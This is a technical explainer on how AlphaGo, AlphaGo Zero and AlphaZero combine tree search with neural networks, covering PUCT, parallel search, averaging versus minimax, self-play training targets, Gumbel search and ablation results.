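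Combining rollouts with the value network made the search more complicated. A rollout usually finished before the value network's evaluation, so AlphaGo kept separate counts and totals for the two and updated them at different times. It added a new position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and adjusted this threshold so that the GPUs running the policy network could keep up. Until the policy network's priors arrived, the search used temporary ones from a simpler policy based on small patterns. AlphaGo also stored moves from the search tree and often played them in rollouts when the same local pattern came up.

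DeepMind dropped rollouts from AlphaGo Zero because the rollout policy depended on human games and hand-designed patterns, and DeepMind wanted to show that a program could do without either. Silver and colleagues also chose the simplest search they could. Since a single network evaluation now returned both the value and the priors, the program could add every new position to the tree immediately.

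No published match isolates the effect of removing rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which still used them, but the two programs also differed in their training data and inputs. Without rollouts, the search depends more on the value network. If the network evaluates a position incorrectly, only further search can correct the error, by reaching either the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

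### Running simulations in parallel

A single search thread would spend most of its time waiting for the network. The first AlphaGo therefore ran 40 threads on one shared tree, using 48 processors and 8 GPUs. In the larger version that played Fan Hui, one machine held the whole tree and sent positions to other machines, which ran the rollouts and the networks. AlphaGo Zero collected positions from several threads and evaluated them with its network eight at a time.

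PUCT has no random element, so parallel threads that start with the same statistics would choose the same moves and examine the same line. To prevent this, the first AlphaGo uses a *virtual loss*, temporarily recording three lost games for a move when a thread passes through it. If a move has $N = 10$, $W = 5$ and $Q = 0.5$, the three losses change these to $N = 13$, $W = 2$ and $Q = 0.15$. The higher visit count also reduces the bonus, so other threads will probably choose a different move. When the real result arrives, the program replaces the three losses with it. After a win, the move has $N = 11$ and $W = 6$.

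The threads still choose moves before the other threads' results are available, so 40 simulations in parallel are generally less useful than 40 in sequence. One alternative is to give each processor its own tree and combine the results at the end. According to *Learning to Play*, this requires less communication but makes the search less efficient, because the processors do not share results during the search. Together, independent trees also explore more widely, which a smaller $c$ can offset.

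### Keeping the tree between moves

After the opponent replies, the new position is often already in the tree. The program then makes it the new root, keeps everything below it and discards the rest. If the opponent plays the reply that the search examined most, much of the earlier search can be reused. In its matches, AlphaGo also kept searching while the opponent was thinking.

The larger AlphaGo Zero added a *transposition table*, which lets the search recognise a position it has already reached through a different order of moves. Chess programs had long used such tables.

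### Alpha-beta search

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs had used *alpha-beta search* for at least forty years. It is based on *minimax*, the rule for perfect play given earlier, but it looks only a limited number of moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches and works back to the root. At each earlier position it keeps the best value for the player to move, whereas AlphaZero averages the values.

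Alpha-beta search saves work by skipping moves that can't affect the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees White at least +0.3. It then examines move B and finds a reply that holds White to −0.2. Black can always choose this reply, so B is worth at most −0.2 to White, and the program can ignore all other replies to B.

If alpha-beta search always examines the best moves first, it evaluates only about the square root of the full number of final positions. With 35 moves per turn, looking eight turns ahead would involve about 2.25 trillion final positions, but alpha-beta search would evaluate roughly 1.5 million. An averaging search cannot skip positions without changing the answer, because every value affects the average.

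The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played evaluated positions with a weighted sum of handmade features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish first played out captures and other forcing moves in a small extra search. Stockfish evaluated about 60 million positions per second, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero.

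Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search differ less in practice than *Learning to Play* suggests when it says that minimax tries every move and Monte Carlo tree search deliberately misses some. Stockfish, which uses minimax, also looks less deeply at moves that seem unpromising, and it drops some lines using rules of thumb that can be wrong. The textbook also shows that both searches fit the same short program, which repeatedly follows a path down the tree and updates it on the way back. The two versions choose the path differently and store different values. Monte Carlo tree search stores averages, while minimax stores upper and lower limits on the value.

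### How averaging dampens errors

Suppose a search has evaluated 100 positions after a move, each really worth +0.2 to White. The network evaluates 99 correctly but gives the last one +1. Averaging the evaluations gives the move a value of +0.208, so the error has little effect. In a minimax search, if White can force that position, the move gets a value of +1, and White may choose it because of that one error.

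A neural network can represent far more than a weighted sum of features, but it may also make odd errors in individual positions. In the 2017 paper that announced AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because it tends to cancel these errors, while minimax carries the largest of them up to the root.

Averaging works best when the errors are unrelated. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, it may make the same mistake in all 100 positions, and the average will be just as wrong. The first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero reduce one kind of shared error by rotating or reflecting each position at random before they evaluate it. Using all eight orientations every time would be more accurate but much slower. In DeepMind's tests for the 2016 paper, a policy network that used all eight won 69% of its games against the match network when neither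 used search, but only 5% when both were part of AlphaGo's search. Each forward pass took 55 milliseconds, compared with 7 for the same network with one orientation.

Silver and colleagues offered the argument as a possible explanation but did not test it by using AlphaZero's network in an alpha-beta search. Later results count against a strong version of it. Stockfish now combines alpha-beta search with a neural network and is rated higher than Leela, so minimax can work despite a network's errors, at least when the network is small and fast.

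### How averaging hides a refutation

Averaging can also hide a problem with a move. Suppose Black has 20 replies to a move White is considering. Nineteen leave White with +0.6, and one refutes the move and leaves White with −0.8. The move is worth −0.8, since Black will choose the refutation. But after one visit to each reply, the move's average is $(19 \times 0.6 - 0.8)/20 = 0.53$, which makes it look excellent.

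The search can correct this. It also uses PUCT to choose Black's replies, from Black's point of view, so the refutation now has by far the highest score and gets nearly all further visits. After 14 more visits, the move's average is below zero. If the search continues long enough, visits to the best reply outnumber all others and the average approaches the minimax value. This has been proven to happen in the limit for the UCT rule.

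The correction takes much longer when the refutation needs several exact moves and the network's evaluation doesn't drop until the last of them. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, measured this in artificial games that lasted 20 turns, with two possible moves at each turn. The first player could force a win by going left at the start and choosing correctly once more later. Going right was a trap, because the opponent could then force a win with two correct moves, even though most endings on that side looked better for the first player. The researchers counted how many simulations UCT needed before the root's average settled above 0.7.

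| Correct second move | Opponent's winning moves in the trap | Simulations if the first results favoured left | Simulations if they favoured right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 36 | 148 |
| Early | Late | 560 | 3,800 |
| Late | Late | 30,000 | 33,000 |

A trap that takes longer to expose costs more simulations even when the first results point the right way, because the search keeps returning to the attractive side and its results stay in the root's average. If a position has $n$ visits and an average of $q$, and every later simulation returns a win, the average reaches a target $\tau$ after

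$$n \cdot \frac{\tau - q}{1 - \tau}$$

more simulations. A position with 1,000 visits and an average of 0.1 needs 2,000 wins in a row to reach 0.7.

These games had no policy or value network, so they show a weakness of averaging rather than how AlphaZero would do. Ramanujan and colleagues also tried UCT in chess, replacing rollouts with the evaluation function of an existing program, GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 simulations, UCT was only about as strong as a minimax search that looked two turns ahead with the same function. Chess has many positions that such a shallow search misjudges. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, the researchers found at least one position where looking eight turns ahead gave a very different value for the best move than looking two ahead. They suspected that UCT's weak play was due more to the nature of chess than to the quality of the evaluation.

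AlphaZero also averages and still beat Stockfish, which suggests that better guidance can make up for much of this weakness. Its value network is much better than the handmade function, and its policy network can pick out a refutation. If a refuting reply has a prior of 0.5, the search will usually try it on the first or second visit. The danger remains when the reply has a low prior or when the loss shows up in the network's evaluations only many moves later. More search does not always help either. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs games, inspired by features of chess, in which UCT makes worse decisions as it searches further.

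### Mixing averages and minimax

Coulom's 2006 paper introducing Monte Carlo tree search, *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used a rule that gradually changes from averaging to minimax as a position gets more simulations. The idea is that an average is safer while the values are noisy, and the best move matters more once they are reliable. Switching is difficult to get right, and Ramanujan and colleagues warn that simply replacing the average with minimax tends to be "very brittle".

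Another approach is to keep both values and combine them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) tested this in Breakthrough, a game in which players race their pieces across the board. The combination still seemed to help when the search also began with prior knowledge about the moves. It helped with minimax weights of 0.5 to 0.6 when the search had one second per move, and with any weight from 0.1 to 0.6 when it had five seconds.

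Whether minimax or averaging works better seems to depend on both the game and the evaluation function. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (2013) cites work in which minimax did much better than averaging in Othello, and preliminary results that favored averaging in a version of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. Theory does not yet settle the question. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a common framework for comparing the average work the two kinds of search need.

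## How self-play turns search into training data

In a match, a program uses its search only to choose moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero also saves the result of each search and trains its network to predict it. The improved network then guides the next searches, which find better moves for the network to learn from.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. Silver and colleagues then run a loop with three parts:

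1. **Play.** The program plays both sides of a game. For every move, it runs 1,600 simulations, stores the share of visits that each legal move received, and uses those shares to pick the move it plays. The shares are the policy's training target, $\pi$.
2. **Label.** When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. It labels every stored position with the result $z$ for the player to move, +1 or −1.
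3. **Train.** The training program draws positions at random from recent games. It adjusts the weights so that the policy output moves towards $\pi$ and the value output towards $z$.

The new network then guides the searches in later games. Playing and training go on at the same time, on different machines.

The program has $\pi$ as soon as a search ends, but it gets $z$ only when the game is over. In the version of the loop in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), the program therefore stores each position with its $\pi$ and adds the result when the game ends. The target $\pi$ also depends more on the network than $z$ does, because it is based largely on the network's own evaluations, which are meaningless at the start of training, while the rules alone determine who won.

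After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. It also discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues saw steady progress throughout, although earlier work had led researchers to expect that self-play would cycle without improving or forget what it had learned.

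### One update, worked through

For each position, training reduces the loss given earlier, $l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with $c$ set to 0.0001. In the worked example above, moves A, B and C received 3, 5 and 0 visits in eight simulations. Dividing these counts by eight gives the policy target, $\pi = (0.375, 0.625, 0)$.

| Move | Network's probability $p$ | Visits | Target $\pi$ | $\pi - p$ | Probability after one step |
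|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.225 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.325 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The second term of the loss changes each move's score (the input to softmax) in proportion to $\pi - p$, so B's score rises and the other two fall. The last column shows the result of adding $\pi - p$ to the scores once, which lowers the second term from 0.94 to 0.81. The term reaches its minimum of 0.66 when $p$ equals $\pi$. A real training step is much smaller, changes weights that every position shares, and averages over 2,048 positions at a time.

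The first term moves the value output towards the game's result, as in the training of the first AlphaGo's value network.

This update lowers C's probability even though no simulation examined C. C is a bad move in this example, but it would still have zero visits if it were the best move, because its score in the search depends only on its prior until the first visit.

### How this differs from the 2016 method

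The first AlphaGo improved its policy network with a policy gradient, which makes every move of a won game more probable and every move of a lost game less probable. If the program had played B in the position above, the two methods would change the three scores in these proportions:

| Method | Result of the game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Win | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Policy gradient | Loss | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
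| Search target | Win or loss | −0.225 | +0.325 | −0.1 |

The policy gradient makes a move more or less likely depending on the result of the whole game, which a blunder a hundred moves later may have decided. The search compares move B with the other moves in the same position, so training makes B more likely even if the program goes on to lose. The game's result affects the policy only indirectly, by training the value output that later searches use.

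This better information is expensive, since each move of a training game takes about 1,600 times as many forward passes.

### Search as policy improvement

Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that repeats two steps. The first estimates how good each position is under the current way of playing, and the second uses those estimates to play better. For a small problem, a computer can do both exactly by keeping a table of all positions. Go has far too many positions for that, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps and stores the results in its network.

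The search's visit counts usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first choice. Both players use the search during self-play, so the value output learns from the finished games to estimate how a game between two searching players would end. When a later search evaluates a new position, the value already reflects some of the look-ahead that would have followed.

Policy iteration traditionally improves a policy by looking one move ahead. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a tree search looks many moves ahead and so can make a larger improvement in each round. But a round of AlphaGo Zero's training isn't guaranteed to improve the policy, because the network reproduces $\pi$ only roughly and the search itself can be wrong.

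### Settings that keep the loop working

A program that always played its favourite move would see the same few games again and again. AlphaGo Zero avoids this in two ways.

It mixes random noise into the priors at the root of each search:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The noise $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the weight on a small number of moves. If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives $\eta_a = 0.2$, its prior rises to about 0.05. In the earlier example, this cuts the wait for the move's first visit from 250,000 simulations to about 100. If the move turns out to be bad, the search stops visiting it.

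The program also chooses some of its moves at random, with probabilities that depend on a *temperature* $\tau$:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves of each training game, $\tau$ is 1, so the program would play A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5%. After that, $\tau$ is close to zero and the program always plays the most visited move. The early moves therefore vary, but the rest of the game is as strong as the search can make it, which matters because $z$ should reflect good play.

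New networks had to pass a test before they could generate games. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both sides using 1,600 simulations per move. It replaced that network if it won more than 55% of the games. A network of equal strength would pass by chance about 2% of the time, and a slightly stronger one that wins 52% of its games in the long run would pass only about one time in ten.

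AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost to save time. A wrong resignation labels every position in the game with the wrong winner, so the program played 10% of games to the end. It used these games to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and set its resignation threshold to keep that rate below 5%.

### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest weights, without testing them first. Silver and colleagues also stopped rotating and reflecting positions, in training and in the search, because the rules of chess and shogi lack those symmetries. AlphaGo Zero's search settings had been tuned for Go, but AlphaZero uses one set of search settings for all three games. Only the root noise differs, because the researchers scaled it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The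 value output predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, so that it can account for draws.

AlphaZero still became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training in Go, so the loop does not depend on the test or the symmetries. Both may have helped, however, since AlphaZero also trained on far more hardware. Later programs have managed without the test too. The low-cost chess program in Bertil Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* plays test matches only before switching to a larger network. Braun first made that decision by comparing training losses, but the program then adopted a network about 270 Elo points weaker than the one it replaced, because the weaker network had trained for longer on the same stored games and fitted them better.

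### Human games compared with self-play

To find out what self-play adds to imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games. They gave it the same search and compared the two players as training went on.

The human-trained player was stronger at first. The self-taught player overtook it and was beating it within 24 hours. As mentioned earlier, the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but this did not make it better at winning. (The paper's main text also credits it with better predictions of who won professional games, but the detailed results show the opposite.)

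The larger AlphaGo Zero network had never seen a human game, yet after 40 days of training it agreed with professionals on 51.3% of their moves. Much of what professionals know about Go apparently follows from the rules and can be rediscovered without human games.

The comparison does not show how far imitating the best professionals would go, because the KGS games came from amateurs. It also covers only imitation alone and self-play alone, leaving out the option of starting with human games and continuing with self-play, as AlphaGo Master did. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, but the two programs also differed in other ways, so human data may not be the reason. The experiment shows that human games are unnecessary for superhuman play, but not that they are harmful as a starting point.

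### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) at University College London independently developed the same loop, which they call *Expert Iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The tree search is a slow "expert" that finds good moves for individual positions. The network is a fast "apprentice" that learns to imitate the expert and generalizes to positions that were never searched. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. Their first version appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published.

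Their experiments used Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network.

After training on 400,000 of this expert's moves, the apprentice, without searching, won 87 of 162 games against it. When the researchers added the apprentice to the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little by comparison, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. One round of the loop produced a much stronger expert, whose moves could train the next apprentice.

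Anthony and colleagues also tested whether the network should learn the expert's visit shares or only its chosen move. In the example above, the first target is 0.375, 0.625, 0 and the second is 0, 1, 0. The two networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% and 47.0%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its visits between them, so training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them. The network can then use more of its capacity for positions where the choice matters.

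Anthony and colleagues then compared Expert Iteration with the policy gradient method used in the first AlphaGo. Both began with the same network, and training time was measured by the number of network evaluations. Expert Iteration learned faster and reached a higher level, and its five training runs differed little. They attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so the network does not overfit to one opponent's play.

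The final program, which added a value network, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Its training used roughly 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. To save computation, the value network was trained on games between apprentices, which take much less computation to play than games between experts but only show how weaker players would finish the game.

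### When the search makes the policy worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives a simple example of search making play worse. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player that picks moves at random with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable moves and plays the better one always scores 0, because it never tries the third.

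A network that plays its highest-probability move without search would also score 0, so the search does no worse in that one game. The greater damage is in training. The target gives the third move a probability of zero, so the network learns to give that move a lower probability, and the next search is even less likely to try it. The same thing happened to move C in the update above. Root noise sometimes brings such a move back into the search, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that adding noise to a network that already plays perfectly can only make it worse.

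With 1,600 simulations the problem is usually small. It becomes serious when there are few simulations relative to the number of legal moves, which is also when training takes little compute.

### What the visit counts approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain why visit counts work well with many simulations and badly with few. They proved that PUCT, the rule which chooses the next move to examine, steers the visit shares towards the solution of this problem:

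$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y} \left[\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here $y$ is any probability distribution over the moves, $N$ is the total number of visits and $|A|$ is the number of moves. The first part rewards probability on moves with high values. The second part is a *regularisation* penalty on distance from the network's policy $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,y) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$. Once the visits outnumber the moves, $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The search therefore stays close to the network's policy when there are few visits, and relies more on its own values as visits accumulate.

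In the example with moves A, B and C, the exact solution after eight simulations is about 0.30, 0.66 and 0.04, if the unvisited C is given a value of 0. The visit shares were 0.375, 0.625 and 0. Only the exact solution gives C any probability, because the penalty becomes infinite if $y$ gives a possible move zero probability. The exact solution therefore never rules out a move just because the search has not reached it.

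Grill and colleagues list two further weaknesses of visit counts. With five simulations, a move's share of visits can only be a multiple of 20%, which is too coarse for a good training target. And if the search finds an excellent move late, that move needs many more visits before its share reflects its value, while the exact solution changes at once.

They tested the exact solution in a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of moves instead of receiving the rules. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the new version was far better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but the two were about level from 24 upwards. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. With 50, the target made no noticeable difference, and a smaller gain came from using the exact solution inside the search,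 where deeper positions still have few visits.

### Learning from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues went further and redesigned the choice of moves at the root so that, if the values are correct, the result cannot be worse on average than the network's own policy. Their method works as follows:

1. The program draws a random number $g(a)$ for each move from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The moves with the highest totals become the candidates. This is equivalent to drawing several different moves at random with the network's probabilities.
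2. It divides the simulations into rounds. All candidates receive equal numbers of visits in a round, and the worse half then drops out. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds, with about 3, 6, 12 and 25 visits for each remaining move.
3. It ranks the candidates by their totals from the first step plus a bonus that rises with their value in the search, and plays the one that is left at the end.

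In the example with values 0, 0 and 1, two simulations now include the third move in about 49% of cases. The program selects it as the best move in all of those cases, so the average score is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the network's policy and 0 for searching only the top two moves.

The training target changes too. The program uses an estimate of the position's average value as the value of any move the search did not visit. These moves count as neither better nor worse than expected, so the network does not learn to avoid them just because there was no time to search them.

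In 9-by-9 Go, standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel programs did at least as well as the originals on the full Go board and about as well in chess. So the method mainly makes it possible to train with few simulations per move, and it improves long searches less.

### Training on a small budget today

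Gumbel search has become a common choice for small search budgets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles it out because most tree search variants have no comparable proof of improvement. *PolarZero* (2025) uses it to speed up training for the design of error-correcting codes, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses it to train players for a single-player puzzle. Researchers are still studying the exact form of the improvement step, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several versions inside Gumbel AlphaZero.

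Training can be cheap without it, however. Braun's chess program learns from ordinary visit counts, but it forces some extra visits to neglected moves and then removes them from the target. Its final training run took 2.5 days on eight rented gaming GPUs and cost $43.20, not counting development. The program reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on Stockfish opponents when it searched 100,000 positions per move. Its training searches grew from 300 to 600 simulations, or roughly 9 to 17 for each legal move in a typical chess position. MuZero had at most 16 simulations for up to 82 moves when it failed in 9-by-9 Go.

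Even 600 simulations gave imperfect targets, leading to the same best move as 10,000 simulations with the same network in only 72.4% of positions. Braun therefore tried to concentrate the search where it would matter most, and the attempts show how hard it is to predict which targets will be useful.

KataGo searches most moves quickly and trains its policy only on a random minority that it searches fully. This helps in Go because games are long and results are scarce. When this method was used in chess, the quick searches took up 42.9% of the search effort and contributed no main policy targets, and Braun saw no sign that the additional games made up for it.

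In another attempt, the network learned to predict how much search each position needed. The resulting targets were, on average, closer to those of a deep search than targets from equal budgets were. But the program trained on them was about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. More than a third of the positions had received only about 36% of the normal budget, and Braun suspects that their targets $\pi$ mostly repeated the network's predictions $p$, in which case training on them would change almost nothing.

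The game results can also be unreliable as training labels. An earlier version of Braun's program saved computation by searching the ends of long games less and leaving those positions out of the training data. As a result, the network did not learn to finish won games, and about 30% of games reached the length limit. These games had no real result, so the program used its own shallow estimate as $z$, and more than a third of new training positions received such a label. The poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, which led to more unfinished games. Braun restored full searches for endings and for the final position of unfinished games. Play recovered, although other changes made at the same time may have contributed.

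### Improvement without search

*On the role of planning*, a study of MuZero across video games, control tasks and 9-by-9 Go, found that look-ahead was most useful during training, where it computes targets and generates data. This raises the question of whether something cheaper could do the same job. Ota and colleagues replaced the search with a formula:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) + \beta \log p(a \mid s)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

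The new policy favours moves with high values but stays close to the old one, as in the analysis by Grill and colleagues. Here, however, $Q$ comes directly from a network output instead of a tree. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the two policies stay, and $\alpha$ keeps some randomness in the new one.

These limits matter in self-play because each side's best policy depends on the other's, and both keep changing. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players keep switching to the best reply, they cycle forever. Ota and colleagues proved that, with their rule, players who start close enough to the solution converge to it in this game if $\alpha(\alpha + 2\beta)$ is greater than 1. With $\beta = 1$, the players converged at $\alpha = 0.5$, which meets the condition, and kept cycling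 at $\alpha = 0.3$, which does not.

On five games, including 9-by-9 Go and chess on a 5-by-5 board, this method trained up to four times as efficiently as existing methods such as AlphaZero's. Search is therefore not the only way to produce good training targets, and on small boards it may not be the most efficient. It is still unclear whether this holds for full-size chess or Go, where longer games and more legal moves make it harder for a network to estimate $Q$ without search.

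## What each part adds to playing strength

DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaGo by removing them and having the resulting programs play each other. Every part mattered, but the number of Elo points a part adds depends on which other parts are present, how fast it runs and how long the program can search.

### Removing parts of the first AlphaGo

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues entered seven versions of AlphaGo in a tournament that also included other Go programs. Each version had 5 seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs.

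| Version | Elo rating | Loss compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2,890 | – |
| Without the value network | 2,416 | 474 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 | 713 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 | 813 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 | 1,433 |

The searches without the policy network still had priors, which came from the simple pattern-based policy that AlphaGo normally uses only until the policy network's output arrives. The 813 points therefore measure the advantage of the policy network over this simpler policy. A search with no priors at all would probably have done worse.

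With any one of its three parts removed, AlphaGo still had a higher rating than Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, which was rated 1,929. With any two removed, its rating was lower than Crazy Stone's.

### Why the losses do not add up

The three separate losses add up to 2,000 points, which would leave a program rated 890. The versions with two parts missing show that such sums are unreliable:

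| Parts removed | Sum of the separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 1,187 | 1,373 |
| Value network and policy network | 1,287 | 1,433 |
| Rollouts and policy network | 1,526 | 1,235 |

The value network and the rollouts both estimate who is winning, so each can partly replace the other. The search has a poorer estimate without one of them, but without both it has none, and the program has to play straight from the policy network. The loss of 1,373 points therefore includes the effect of losing the search itself.

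The versions also used hardware differently. Adding the policy network gained 959 points in a search with only rollouts, but 522 in a search with only the value network. Rollouts run on ordinary processors, so the rollout version left all eight GPUs idle until the policy network was added. In the value network version, adding the policy network left the value network with six GPUs instead of eight.

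The ratings are approximate because one number per program cannot show how it performs against each opponent. The version without the policy network is rated 560 points above the bare policy network, so it should have won 96% of their games, but it won 52%, with a margin of error from 35% to 67%. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight. The full system's lead is much more certain, since it won at least 95% of its games against every other version.

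### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero allows a simpler comparison, because it has one network and no rollouts. Silver and colleagues entered both the full program and its bare network in a tournament with 5 seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's bare network | 3,055 |

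Search added 2,130 Elo points. According to the Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 211,000. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the figure depends on results against opponents of intermediate strength and on the formula holding across a very large rating gap. The formula works well across a smaller gap. Based on their ratings, AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of the 100 games in their match.

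Games between related programs can also inflate ratings. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. But only AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee played in these matches, so the upper part of the scale still depends on games between DeepMind's own programs. We can safely conclude that AlphaGo Zero would almost never lose to its bare network, but the gap may not be exactly 2,130 points.

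Because the bare network was trained using search, the 2,130 points cover only what search adds during play. The paper includes no version trained without search, so it cannot show how much search contributes in total.

The 2016 and 2017 rating scales differ, but their lower parts roughly agree because DeepMind fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their 2016 ratings. The gap between the bare network and the full program grew from 1,373 points to 2,130, but the 757-point increase can't be attributed to search alone, because the hardware, networks and training had also changed. The value estimates had improved too, which helps only the full program during play, since the bare network uses only the policy output.

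### Gains from the network's design

AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee came partly from a better network design. To measure this, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

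Together, the two changes add about 1,200 points, while AlphaGo Zero's total lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446. All four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced, so even the oldest design benefited from its training method, and the remaining 250 points can't be treated as the full contribution of learning from self-play. The first 600 points also have more than one cause, because the residual network was much deeper, with 39 convolutional layers in its main body compared with 12.

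### How a better part can make a worse program

A network that plays better by itself can weaken the full program if it is slower, as happened when DeepMind averaged the policy network's output over all eight orientations of the board. The full set of results from the 2016 paper shows how the advantage disappears. Each row gives a policy network's results against the one AlphaGo used in its match:

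| Filters per layer | Orientations averaged | Time per forward pass | Games won without search | Games won inside AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 (match network) | 1 | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 2 | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 256 | 4 | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 256 | 8 | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Without search, each network runs once per move, so its speed doesn't affect the result. Inside AlphaGo, speed matters because a slower network evaluates fewer positions in the same time. The network that averages over eight orientations takes 55.3 milliseconds per evaluation and can evaluate less than a tenth as many positions as the match network. Its lead of about 140 Elo points without search becomes a deficit of about 510 with search. By contrast, the smallest network lost nearly two thirds of its games without search but did slightly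 better than the match network inside AlphaGo.

The supervised policy served the search better than the stronger self-play policy did. Speed doesn't explain this, since the two networks had the same structure. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose from a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. A network playing alone needs to rank the best move first, but in a search it only needs to give that move a prior high enough for the search to try it. Very low priors are harmful because the search takes a hundred times longer to first visit a move when its prior is ten times smaller.

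But AlphaGo's value network worked better when trained on games played by the self-play policy than on games played by the supervised policy, so the best combination used a different policy for each purpose.

### How strength grows with search

In another tournament from the 2016 paper, AlphaGo had 2 seconds per move and varying amounts of hardware:

| Search threads | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
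| 1 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,393 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,564 |
| 8 | 8 | 2,665 |
| 16 | 8 | 2,778 |
| 32 | 8 | 2,867 |
| 40 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 40, distributed | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64, distributed | 280 | 3,168 |

Going from 1 to 40 threads added 687 points. Going from 1 to 2 threads added 190 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 89. Some of this decline comes from the inefficiency of parallel search, so the same number of additional simulations would add more than the table shows if they ran one after another.

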